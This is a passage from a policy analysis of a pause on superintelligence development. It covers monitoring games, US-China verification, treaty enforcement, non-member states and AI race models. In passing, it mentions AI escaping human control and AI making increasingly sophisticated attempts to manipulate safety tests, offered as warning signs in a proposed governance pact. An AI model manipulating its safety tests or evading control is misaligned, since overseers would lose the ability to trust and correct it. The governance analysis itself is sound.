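Later in the pause, the follower would need less than twelve months to catch up, because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more computing power. After a year of the pause the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. A rule that guaranteed detection within ten months would therefore be adequate at the start of the pause but not a year later.

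Gan defines the "response window" as the time left for detection after allowing for the time it takes to restart development. The window opens when the cheating starts, not when it is discovered. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need, and monitoring may eventually cost more than the agreement is worth.

In Gan's main example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5 and a race at 1. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would cheat. If a country is caught cheating in time, its rival restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only 1, the value of a race. If the probability of being caught in time is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, which falls to the 2.5 from mutual restraint when *q* reaches about 32%.

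Keeping *q* at 32% costs more as the window shrinks. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains from restraint over racing. The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is down to 6.9 months, and that happens 18.9 months into the pause. Changes to the example move the date a good deal:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
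| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and both verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

Shared safety research makes restraint safer and therefore more valuable, so parties have less to gain by cheating. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. With cheaper monitoring, Gan's game stops applying after 31.8 months, not because the agreement collapses but because the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

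### How far to trust the dates

These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the cost of monitoring and the values that countries place on survival and control, and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values. The six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, and a breakout by the leader is decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

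The result is even more sensitive to how dangerous a race would be. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses risks based on that scenario instead of the game's milder ones, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even if it catches the follower cheating, since a race would probably be fatal. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after safety research has made racing less dangerous, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At a risk of 25%, the countries gain so little from restraint that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

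Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the model's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Cheating would therefore benefit the follower only if it could use a temporary lead to do lasting damage.

A 32% chance of being caught may deter a government that weighs its gains and losses as Gan supposes, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of escaping detection. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, their chance of catching a cheat within the first twelve months would be only 49%. That would give little reassurance to Arland, which fears for its survival. An agreement has to reassure frightened parties as well as deter calculating ones, which probably takes much more monitoring than Gan's minimum.

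The model's finding that the time available to detect a breach shrinks is more convincing than its dates. As long as compute keeps growing and the rules stay the same, a secret project takes less time. Governments could respond by shortening the deadline for detection each year. They could also limit the production of new chips, since the time available shrinks in the model only because compute grows.

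### What the two powers could test together

On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers from China and Western countries. It draws on past cooperation to examine what the United States and China could check about each other's AI, and aims to turn broad goals into concrete claims that an outsider can verify. An inspector could test a claim that a particular data centre had trained no model above an agreed size since March, but could not test the talk in Shenzhen of keeping AI under human control.

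Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. An audit, for example, is a form of oversight, a cryptographic record provides proof, and a sensor on a data centre's power supply is part of the infrastructure. Using several together makes sense because a forged record would still have to match the auditors' findings and the sensor's readings.

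As a first step, Shih and colleagues recommend research and development that both sides can trust. If an American company designed a sensor alone, Chinese officials would have good reason to worry about what else the sensor recorded. Engineers from both countries could build it together and try to defeat it before either government relied on it. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, as well as discussion with governments and industry.

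Others in both countries have made compatible proposals. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. This would give the dialogue a practical task without requiring either side to accept a limit first.

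The preparation time depends on how much disruption governments will accept. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready, so a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort. So inspectors could probably verify a crude treaty now for the chips they know about, but few governments would accept the disruption.

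### The cost of openness

Inspection can reveal things that a country has good reason to hide, such as how a company trains its models, what customers ask those models, or how to steal the weights. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model accounts for the resources spent on monitoring but not for this danger.

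Leaks from inspections could also shorten the time available to respond. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Careless inspections would shorten it by teaching the follower what the leader knows, and severe enough leaks could make cheating easier than it was before inspections began.

Engineers have a partial answer. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that the program ran correctly. An American developer could use this method to show Chinese inspectors that a training run stayed under the cap without revealing the model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends proving narrow claims of this kind and supporting them with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Some recent Nvidia chips already have suitable features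 for less sensitive work, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, but the most sensitive computations would require large investments in security.

Cryptography can't hide where data centres are, so a register of every large one would also serve as a list of targets for a government planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja discuss.

Efforts to detect breaches may also harm citizens. Scher's mechanisms include monitoring software on researchers' devices and official review before publication. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, so it makes sense to set them up first.

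### What verification does for honest parties

An honest country needs a quick way to clear itself of suspicion, as Arland's rival does with its smelter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other has no right to refuse. No country has used this power. Countries might make more use of a right to *invite* inspectors to their own sites, since that wouldn't involve accusing anyone.

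The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists the burden of proving a negative among the problems of verification. Arland's rival can open the smelter, but it can't prove that it has no hidden data centre. Keeping complete records of its chips and routinely opening sites that others ask about would reduce the doubt, but even an honest country couldn't give Arland certainty.

Verification also helps parties that break rules by accident. Scher proposes that companies register research plans in advance, so that officials can warn them before they start something prohibited. Corvia could have submitted its plan to refine its model and learned that its neighbours counted the extra compute. Registration would also leave Drusa with fewer excuses, because a company that had skipped registration could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rule.

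## Whether a breach could be stopped, and what to do about states that stay outside

If inspectors found Drusa's hidden data centre, they would have no police to call. They could only tell the other governments, which would have to decide what to do.

### Enforcement without a higher authority

A national court can order a company to stop and have its computers seized, but nobody can do that to a great power. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could block action against itself.

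Treaties between strong states therefore rely on what the members can do to one another. The simplest method is reciprocity. A government keeps its tariffs low partly because its trading partners would otherwise raise theirs. Reciprocity works badly for a halt on superintelligence, because responding in kind to a rival's secret training run means starting another dangerous one.

Members can respond to a breach by withholding something the violator wants, such as chips or access to markets, but only if they have been supplying it. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. Governments that saw this have reason to doubt promises of benefits for good behaviour.

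The same deal prevented permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025. An AI treaty could similarly stop chip deliveries to an accused state unless the other members voted to continue them, though the United States and China would first have to agree that the rule applied to them too.

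The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued in July that binding agreements between the two powers "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. It expects each to reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. That approach needs no enforcement, but it would produce only the precautions each government is willing to take alone.

### The measures in the draft treaty

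Scher and colleagues propose a sequence that starts with a question and can end with an air strike:

| Measure | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within 5 days | Any member |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors must get access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in any one country | Executive Council |
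| Finding of a violation | The council can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions | Executive Council |
| Outside pressure | Members restrict trade, assets and visas, or appeal to the Security Council | Individual members |
| "Protective actions" | Members sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks, seize chips, or strike AI facilities | Any member with credible evidence |

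Except in emergencies, a member must try the milder measures before it uses force. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. It must publish a statement identifying its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards.

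The council needs the consent of both the United States and China, so it could rule against any member except these two founders, the members most likely to build superintelligence. Between them, the draft amounts to an agreed list of what each may do to the other. If China cheated, it could block a formal finding against itself, but the United States could still attack on its own authority. If China then called the attack unjustified, the United States could block a formal finding to that effect.

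### Whether a clear threat prevents miscalculation

Many treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think their agreement depends on deterrence, and because a written rule can limit what an attacker may do.

"Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, because they would die too. A leader might still try if they thought superintelligence had a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and only a 5% chance of killing everyone. But even this leader probably wouldn't risk it if the major powers made clear that they would treat such a project as a threat to their own lives.

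Suppose the leader values success at 10 points and counts disaster as a loss of 50. The project is then worth 9.5 − 2.5, or 7 points. If the coalition stopped it, the leader would lose 15 points in data centres and trade, so the leader should give up if the chance of being stopped is above about 32%. Now suppose the coalition would act 60% of the time but has been vague about it, and the leader guesses 20%. The leader goes ahead, and the coalition probably launches an attack that a clearer warning would have prevented.

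That is a good argument for clarity, but the leader also has to believe the warning. A coalition would risk war over a data centre only if it expected superintelligence to be catastrophic. A leader who finds that fear absurd may conclude that the coalition is bluffing.

The legal basis is weak too. Scher and colleagues rely on the UN Charter's right of self-defence. Some lawyers argue that this right covers an imminent attack, but even then it is hard to apply it to a training run. Members could perhaps consent in advance to certain actions on their own territory. Estavia, which never signed, has given no such consent, and under Article 103 the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The coalition could ask the Security Council to authorise force against Estavia. Even with the United States and China in favour, the resolution would need nine of the council's fifteen votes and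 no veto from Russia, Britain or France. If the target were a permanent member, it could veto the resolution.

A government may also attack by mistake. The draft requires "credible evidence", but the attacker is the first to judge what is credible. After Arland saw the windowless building, it still thought there was a 57% chance that its rival was complying. If it had bombed the building on that evidence, it would have destroyed a smelter.

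The most serious objection is that an attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. The promise not to retaliate offers little protection, since it would come from a government already breaking the rest of the treaty. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* accepts even war if it would save humanity. That position makes sense if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but a government that puts the risk at 5% or 10% could reasonably fear the war more.

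A treaty makes force somewhat less dangerous than the unilateral sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, because the target has accepted the rule and had a chance to explain itself and admit inspectors. But these advantages are smallest in an emergency, when an attacker may not wait for explanations or inspections, and a state outside the treaty never accepted the rule.

### When the careful stop and the reckless carry on

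A treaty that only cautious states join could make the world less safe. In a simple example, ten developers have an equal chance of building superintelligence first. Six are careful and would run a 10% risk of catastrophe, while four are reckless and would run a 30% risk. The average risk is 18%. If the six careful developers stop and the others carry on, one of the reckless four will finish first and the risk rises to 30%. The treaty reduces the risk only if its members have more than a 40% chance of stopping the other four, although even a failed attempt might delay them.

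MIRI acknowledges this problem and lists several others. Members have to pay to monitor outsiders, which discourages small countries from joining. A member could secretly move its research to a country outside the agreement. Companies in such countries could undercut competitors that have to pay for safety and monitoring, and those competitors would lobby their own governments to stay out. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a small number of emigrants could help an outsider a great deal.

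MIRI proposes both rewards and penalties to bring these states in. Members would get supervised use of the coalition's computers for purposes such as medicine, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders would lose access to chips and chipmaking machines, and members could ban imports of their AI services. The ban on assisting prohibited research would also apply to members' citizens abroad, so a researcher who moved to Estavia to work on superintelligence would risk arrest.

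MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. The International Science and Technology Center, which began work in 1994, set a precedent by giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs.

The chip supply chain gives the coalition its strongest leverage, because few companies can make advanced chips. If the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands all joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art chips. The outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The coalition would have less leverage if China stayed outside, because China is trying to reproduce every stage of the supply chain, though MIRI describes its progress as slow.

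Waiting for an outsider's chips to wear out may not be enough, however. If it has 10,000 chips and loses a fifth of them each year, it has about 5,100 after three years. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, those chips can do what 138,000 would do today. Even if efficiency improves by only 50% a year, they can do what about 17,000 would. MIRI expects an outsider with little compute to need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That is plausible for a state working alone, but a shortage of chips would probably not stop its research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in two leading models could be developed on fewer than eight H100s.

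### Three precedents for enforcement

| Precedent | What others enforced | Against whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Inspections, then UN sanctions | North Korea, which left in 2003 | It tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons |
| Montreal Protocol | Bans on trade in CFCs and some products containing them | Countries that had not joined | Every country eventually joined |
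| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Destruction of enrichment plants | An NPT member without nuclear weapons | The plants are wrecked, but uranium is missing and inspectors cannot reach the bombed sites |

**The Non-Proliferation Treaty**, in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, which accept inspections. Nearly every country belongs, and far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than many experts once expected. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea has them too, and Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop it. India's case is also a problem for a coalition that wants to keep outsiders under pressure, because in 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology lifted their restrictions on civilian nuclear trade with India.

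MIRI hopes to match or exceed the NPT's level of adherence. Four new nuclear powers in half a century is a fairly good record for weapons that each has an interest in not using. But by MIRI's account, a single outsider with a superintelligence could kill everyone, so an AI treaty with the same record would have failed.

Members of the Montreal Protocol banned CFC imports from non-members in 1990 and CFC exports to them in 1993. They also restricted products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same limits as members. South Korea, which relied heavily on exports, joined in 1992, partly to avoid the bans.

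This is encouraging for a ban on AI services from outside the coalition. A company in Estavia that wanted foreign customers would have good reason to lobby for the country to join. But the ban would not give a secret military project the same incentive, because such a project has no customers.

**The strikes on Iran** are the closest precedent for protective actions, and Scher and colleagues and *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* cite them. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, the day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, and the United States joined in nine days later. In November 2026, Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported that the attacks had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran had not said what became of its highly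 enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, and had not let inspectors into the bombed sites. In the latest quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

Iran blames the attacks for the standoff. It told the IAEA's board that countries that valued inspections would never have bombed sites already under inspection, and that new visits would help them plan another attack. On 30 November, Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported that Iran had again rejected the agency's inspection demands. Members of Iran's parliament have also pushed to leave the NPT. They submitted a bill in September (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)) and debated leaving in November (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear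 doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)).

The strikes on Iran show that a stronger power can destroy large facilities quickly, but not that this ends a programme. They also left outsiders knowing less about what remained. Iran may have other motives for refusing inspectors, but the attacks gave it an argument that other governments will understand. Strikes on data centres could have a similar result, since a government could copy its model weights to another site beforehand.

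Iran is not a nuclear power, so its case does not test action against one. The case also counts against the idea that the use of force stays limited. The 2025 campaign lasted 12 days, but by November 2026 the United States had been at war with Iran for nine months, although it had not launched another major attack on the nuclear sites.

### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, thinks finance is a better model than nuclear arms control. *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) argues that this is because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities. Under the proposal, independent panels would judge whether companies and states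 met agreed standards. Those that did would gain market access, and those that didn't would face rising costs. A broad coalition such as the G20 would apply the pressure, because an understanding between Washington and Beijing would not be enough.

In September 2026, Wagman applied this approach to rivals that expect each other to cheat. They would need to agree only on the catastrophes that neither wants, not on privacy, censorship or military AI. Instead of setting a permanent speed limit, they would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If those signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the parties would slow or pause specified work before it arrived.

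Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying makes sense. A penalty turned Arland's prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem in the same way. Arland did not have to like its rival, but it needed a high enough chance of catching it cheating. Dong, writing from Beijing, similarly argues that Cold War arms control used satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections instead of waiting for trust.

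Like a conditional treaty, such a pact is probably easier to sign than a permanent limit, but most of the warning signs appear first inside companies. If Arland's evaluators said that AI was doing 60% of a company's research and the company said 35%, the pact would need someone whose estimate both countries accepted. It would also need penalties severe enough to matter. FATF has no legal power over states, as Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) explain, but a country on its lists may lose foreign investment and relationships with foreign banks. Shutting the United States or China out of world markets without hurting everyone else is much harder.

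### Penalties for honest breaches

FATF's most useful lesson for AI may be its use of separate lists for countries that cooperate and countries that don't. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study of how the lists affect money flows, countries on the grey list have promised to work with FATF on their failings, while those on the black list have done too little and are not cooperating. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, says that FATF does not call for sanctions against grey-listed countries and that many leave the list within five years.

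An AI treaty could make the same distinction. The lists depend on what a country does after others find the problem, so no one would have to judge a government's intentions. If Arland stopped its secret run and admitted inspectors, it would get closer monitoring and lose the model it had trained, but would keep its chips. If Drusa refused, it would face sanctions. But five years is far too long to correct a training run. Even the milder list can do harm. U4 warns that banks and donors may pull back from grey-listed countries, which hurts the poorest most.

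Arland should still lose the model. If it kept what it had gained, Drusa could cheat, confess and come out ahead.

The procedure for settling disputes can also help a state that cheats. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state has five days to explain a suspicious training run. In that time, 10,000 H100s at full capacity could do about four times as much training as the treaty allows. The run should therefore stop as soon as another member questions it, and resume if the explanation is satisfactory. This would delay Corvia by a few days while it argued about how to count compute, but it would deny Drusa most of the benefit of stalling. Members would need to limit these challenges, or a rival could halt every run with groundless ones.

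Advance notice of an inspection gives a cheat time to hide evidence. The draft allows up to 24 hours before inspectors enter a suspected site, and lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. These measures would catch a lorry full of chips but might miss somebody deleting files, so the site's network connections and computer records would need protection too.

Grace periods suit some breaches much better than others. A country that finds unregistered chips in a university basement could have 30 days to declare them without penalty, as long as it switched them off immediately. Drusa might use such an amnesty to declare half its hidden chips and look honest, but inspectors would at least know about that half.

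Repeated breaches deserve less patience than a single one. Suppose 10% of members are cheats. Each year, other members have a 50% chance of catching any given cheat, and an honest member has a 10% chance of breaching by accident. After one known breach, the chance that a member is a cheat is about 36%. After breaches in two successive years, it is about 74%. A mild penalty for the first breach and a severe one for the second would therefore fit the evidence fairly well.

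Withdrawal is the hardest case to handle, because a state can use the treaty's protection while it prepares and then leave lawfully. The NPT requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors demanded to see suspected nuclear sites, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it decided to leave in January 2003, it argued that only one day of the notice period remained.

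Scher and colleagues would make a departing state give up its chips, and they mention stronger options. The United States and China could each install switches that permanently disable the other's chip clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. All of these would stop a cheat more reliably than sanctions, but an honest member might fear that a rival would misuse them.

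For a party like Arland, the reasons for leaving matter as much as the notice period. The NPT requires a withdrawing state to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision. Scher and colleagues' draft omits this requirement. An AI treaty could restore it and also have inspectors investigate those events as soon as the notice arrived. If Arland cited the building in the desert, inspectors would visit within days, and Arland could cancel its withdrawal once it learned that the building was a smelter.

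## Whether sharing would keep any one actor from decisive control

Enforcement works only if other states find a secret project and dare to act against it. Supporters of sharing hope to make any lead less dangerous in the first place, by giving several countries the technology or a say over it. Their argument has five premises:

1. A large enough lead in AI could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage.
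2. Sharing narrows leads.
3. Actors with nearly equal AI restrain one another.
4. Sharing lowers the risk of domination by more than it raises the risk of accidents and misuse.
5. The shared project doesn't itself become the actor that controls everyone.

If no lead could be decisive, nobody would need sharing to protect against domination, though it might still be fair. If a lead could be decisive but one of the later premises is false, sharing may fail to protect anyone and could make matters worse.

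### From a better model to domination

Amodei warned in September 2026 that if Chinese projects took the lead in AI, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls this argument "more asserted than demonstrated". A country with the best model would still have to obtain the minerals, make the parts, build the factories, train the engineers and get the drones to the war, and it could be behind in most of these.

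Bauschard would ask whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, beats the other side's countermeasures and outlasts the next model release, and whether an army can use it at scale. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's AI would remain an obedient tool of the state.

Bauschard accepts that a specific gap could be serious, for example if a country's AI could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems can't detect, counter or recover from. Cyberattack seems the most plausible way to turn a better model quickly into power over others, because it needs no new factories. The gap between the United States and China in cyber capability also looks fairly wide. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government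 testers found the Chinese model Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best recent models at cyber tasks.

Even so, a country that could black out its rival's cities would not necessarily control the rival, which might still have nuclear missiles. Nobody has shown that a lead of a few months in today's models would be decisive. The case for the first premise depends mostly on whether leads will get much larger.

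### How wide the lead is, and how fast methods spread

By most estimates, Chinese models are a little over half a year behind American ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. But that same month Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. These results don't have to conflict, because when most good models score near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can represent months of work.

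A harder test can make the same model look much further behind. In late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis added more software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions to its index. 祁瑞峰, an AI entrepreneur writing on the Chinese site ifeng in December, notes that a Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version but twelfth on the new one. It scored 47, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

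China also has much less computing infrastructure. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres, though definitions vary and data centres differ in how many AI chips they hold. Access to foreign computers makes up part of the difference. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, usually puts out a major release every six months, and expects that to become twelve months or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

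Methods spread quickly even when their owners try to keep them to themselves. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The Decoder reported that the British testing institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts interviewed for *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for China's progress.

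In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that for anyone planning a slowdown, it is more useful to ask how far behind Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down than how far behind they are now. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage and the use of American models in research. The more China's progress depends on American progress, the longer an American lead would survive a slowdown.

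All this supports the second premise for software. Methods and weights narrow a lead when they spread, whether or not anyone agreed to share them. But they don't narrow the difference in chips.

Automated research could widen a lead in capability even if the gap in months stayed the same. Gan's scale of capability runs from 0, when the leader begins its 18-month sprint to AI that surpasses human scientists, to 1, when it builds that AI. The leader covers the second half of the scale in only about three months. By Gan's formula, a rival that stayed six months behind would trail by about 0.06 when the leader was at 0 and by about 0.71 when the leader reached 1.

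Gan assumed the size of this speed-up, so the numbers only illustrate how it could happen. But Mowshowitz made a similar observation about actual models in *On Kimi K3*. He guessed that the Chinese model was about six months behind, a smaller gap than before, but added that "the months are denser now". 祁瑞峰 likewise suspects that recursive self-improvement is becoming an important reason for the American lead. A lead of 0.71 on Gan's scale would be much harder to dismiss than today's, though Bauschard's questions about factories and armies would still apply.

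### Whether near-equals restrain one another

Two countries with similar AI can use it to protect themselves against each other. If Arland has a model as good as its rival's, it can find and fix security flaws in its own software before the rival attacks. In a small example from 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack, according to The Decoder.

In his paper on openness, Bostrom doubts that a balance between many AI systems would protect people. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may share a flaw and fail together. The systems also might not restrain one another in ways that benefit us. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived beside them. He compares people in such a world to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to survive by siding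 with whichever coalition of stronger states was winning.

An agreement between near-equals is also harder to police. If the follower in Gan's example has as much compute as the leader, it can overtake a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A pause could then begin only if monitoring cost less than Gan assumes, for example half as much.

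If the countries are exactly equal, a secret project puts the cheat ahead immediately. How long a pause can hold then depends on how large a lead the cheat needs to dominate the other country. At Gan's original costs, no pause can hold if six months of full-speed progress is enough. A pause can hold for about a year if the cheat needs 12 months of progress, and for almost two years if it needs 18.

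Equality between parties works best as a restraint when a small lead is worth little, but the danger of one party dominating is also smaller in that case. If even a brief lead would be decisive, equal parties have good reason to fear each other, which weakens the argument for sharing.

### How a close race makes developers careless

The fear of losing a close race may also make everyone less careful. The race model that Roussel and colleagues extended comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which also appeared as a journal article in 2016. It works like this:

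1. Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

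A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added a risk *ε* of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

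$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the team simply chooses complete safety.

When *µ* is 2, the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution. If *e* is 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five choose a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With *µ* at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

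| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Disaster is more likely here when there are more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of where each team stands. A team that knows a rival is close can cut its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing about its position has to choose one level of safety for every situation.

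More teams can, however, make the race safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own level. With *µ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.8 and *e* is 1, the risk of disaster is 20%. If the leader shares its methods and its lead falls to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%. But if sharing also gives the teams a stake in each other's success, so that *e* falls to 0.25, the risk returns to 20%. By this formula, sharing methods makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

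That is a demanding condition, but Armstrong and colleagues still suggest that rivals share technology, agree on common aims or merge their projects to reduce enmity. Merging also leaves fewer teams. The model also leaves out a good deal. It covers a single race in which every precaution slows a team down, whereas a real developer may also lose customers if its product is dangerous.

The finding about knowledge doesn't mean that inspections are harmful, because the teams in the model have no agreement and use what they learn about rivals only to decide how hard to race. Under a treaty, proof that a rival has stopped training is a reason not to resume. Details about how close the rival is to a breakthrough are riskier, which is another reason for inspectors to verify narrow claims and keep the rest private. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, though, that secrecy can make it harder to build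 the trust an agreement needs.

### What openness gives and takes away

Bostrom's paper shows why a close race is dangerous. Suppose a developer's AI works, but making it safe will take six more months. A developer with a year's lead can take that time without being overtaken. But if it has published its code, a less careful rival may finish first. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

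Openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise advanced AI, but it's hard to predict who would gain influence instead. If everyone has the code and chips are scarce, power goes to whoever can buy the most chips, which favours governments and companies that are already rich. If chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group could win by adding that idea to everyone else's published work.

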